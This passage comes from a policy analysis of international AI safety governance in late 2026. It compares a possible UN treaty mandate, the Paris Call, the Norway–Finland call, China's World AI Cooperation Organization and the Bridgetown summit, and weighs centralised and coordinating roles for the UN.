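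The United States could not defeat a mandate by itself. If the 117 states that appointed the Panel all voted in favour, opponents would need 59 votes to block it under the two-thirds rule and 117 under a simple majority. In the vote on the Panel, only Paraguay sided with the United States. But many of the 117 may see a treaty differently, and American diplomats would lobby much harder. Washington could also obstruct the talks by withholding money. Its funding cuts have already hurt the UN, and a negotiating committee would have to pay for meeting rooms, interpreters and staff.

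A mandate in December 2027 would come shortly after Guterres's deadline, and negotiations would only then begin. Governments would finish a text in mid-2028 if they worked as fast as the negotiators of the nuclear weapons ban, or at the end of 2032 if they took as long as the cybercrime negotiators. A non-binding framework by November 2027 is much more plausible, because the Assembly could adopt it as a resolution, using the common understandings as a first draft.

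### What smaller groups agreed on

Governments working outside the UN produced texts more quickly. President Emmanuel Macron launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, two weeks before Bridgetown. *Finland’s AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that the participants pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. The signatories promise outside testing only "where appropriate" and set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026).

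The reported number of signatories varies by date and source. The Next Web gives six countries and ten companies for 9 November. By 20 November the UN referred to 17 states and ten developers, and on 23 November Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. More countries probably joined after the launch. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed at the start, but Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not.

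At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. A permanent organisation can hire staff, hold regular meetings and fund projects, none of which the Paris signatories have arranged. But the agreement sets up a forum, and it is not yet clear what its members will have to do about frontier models.

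| | Supporters | Main commitment or request | Weakness for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 founding countries, led by China | Set up a permanent organisation | The United States is outside it |
| Norway–Finland call, September 2026 | 32 states and the European Commission by 20 November | Mandatory testing before release, shared incident reports, and a possible international institution | A request to others, with no duties for the signatories |
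| Paris Call, November 2026 | 18 leaders and 11 AI leaders, by Macron's count | Test powerful models and share warnings | Voluntary, with outside testing only "where appropriate" |
| Bridgetown Call to Action, November 2026 | Issued by a summit of more than 250 participants | Invest in AI capacity in the Global South | No negotiated commitments |

The Paris Call arguably has the most practical value, because some of the companies that signed it train frontier models and could carry out its promises immediately, though they could also stop at any time. Macron suggested in Bridgetown that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles, so companies that refused would lose that access. His 18 states would first have to write that condition into law, and those in the European Union could not do so individually without disrupting the single market.

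Guterres's framework, the Norway–Finland call and the Paris Call overlap on two subjects: external testing of powerful models and sharing information about serious incidents. They differ mainly in how much choice they leave to developers. Delegates consulting on the common understandings could start with those two subjects, which many governments could agree to without reversing a position. Finland's minister for communications, Lulu Ranne, already links two of the texts, saying in Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* that the Bridgetown summit heeded the Norway–Finland call.

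### Lead negotiator, coordinator or place of approval

Governments disagree about what the UN should do with these texts. China and France both want it to lead, but China stresses broad consensus and every country's right to technology, while Barrot spoke of rules, safeguards and supervision. Guterres argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because no other organisation represents the whole world. He said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI. This cannot be literally true, because every UN member could join the talks that created the Dialogue. The figure probably comes from the Advisory Body's count of states outside seven early initiatives. His broader point that many countries have been left out does hold for the summits where mostly rich countries set the terms.

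Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared earlier international regimes to examine the case for one central institution in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They found that a central body can have more political influence and saves governments the expense of following many forums. That saving is greatest for countries like Barbados, which cannot send experts to Paris, Shanghai, Geneva and New York. But central institutions tend to be slow and hard to change, and strict rules discourage states from joining. The researchers warned that locking in a badly designed institution could be worse than having none.

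They wrote before the release of ChatGPT, and the pace of AI since then has strengthened the objection about slowness. The argument about participation is also stronger, since governments and companies have created several more forums. Guterres's framework would avoid some of the rigidity because governments could easily revise a non-binding text, but it would lack the authority that makes a central institution worth having.

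Gill's description of the framework fits a more modest role for the UN, that of coordinating what others do. Countries would keep their own laws and smaller groups would keep making their own agreements, while UN bodies supplied common terms, comparable tests and a shared list of incidents. Most experts at the Brookings discussion in July were optimistic, which gives this approach some support. Coordination does not need American ratification and could begin in 2027. But it works only if the groups want compatible rules, and the United States and China were building rival groups all summer.

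Third, the leading AI powers could make a deal elsewhere and bring it to the Assembly for approval. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 came about largely this way. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a small disarmament committee in Geneva, other countries won some changes, and the Assembly then commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Almost every country has since joined.

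This route would suit limits on training better than the other routes, because the United States and China, the two governments that matter most, would have accepted the text before anyone else voted on it. But it depends on the two reaching a deal, and in December 2026 the Associated Press still listed AI among the subjects dividing the Council's permanent members. It would also leave small states to approve terms that others had written. Mottley complained in Bridgetown that such states often have no say in the rules that affect them. Many of them gave up the right to nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and have spent decades demanding the disarmament that the nuclear powers promised in return.
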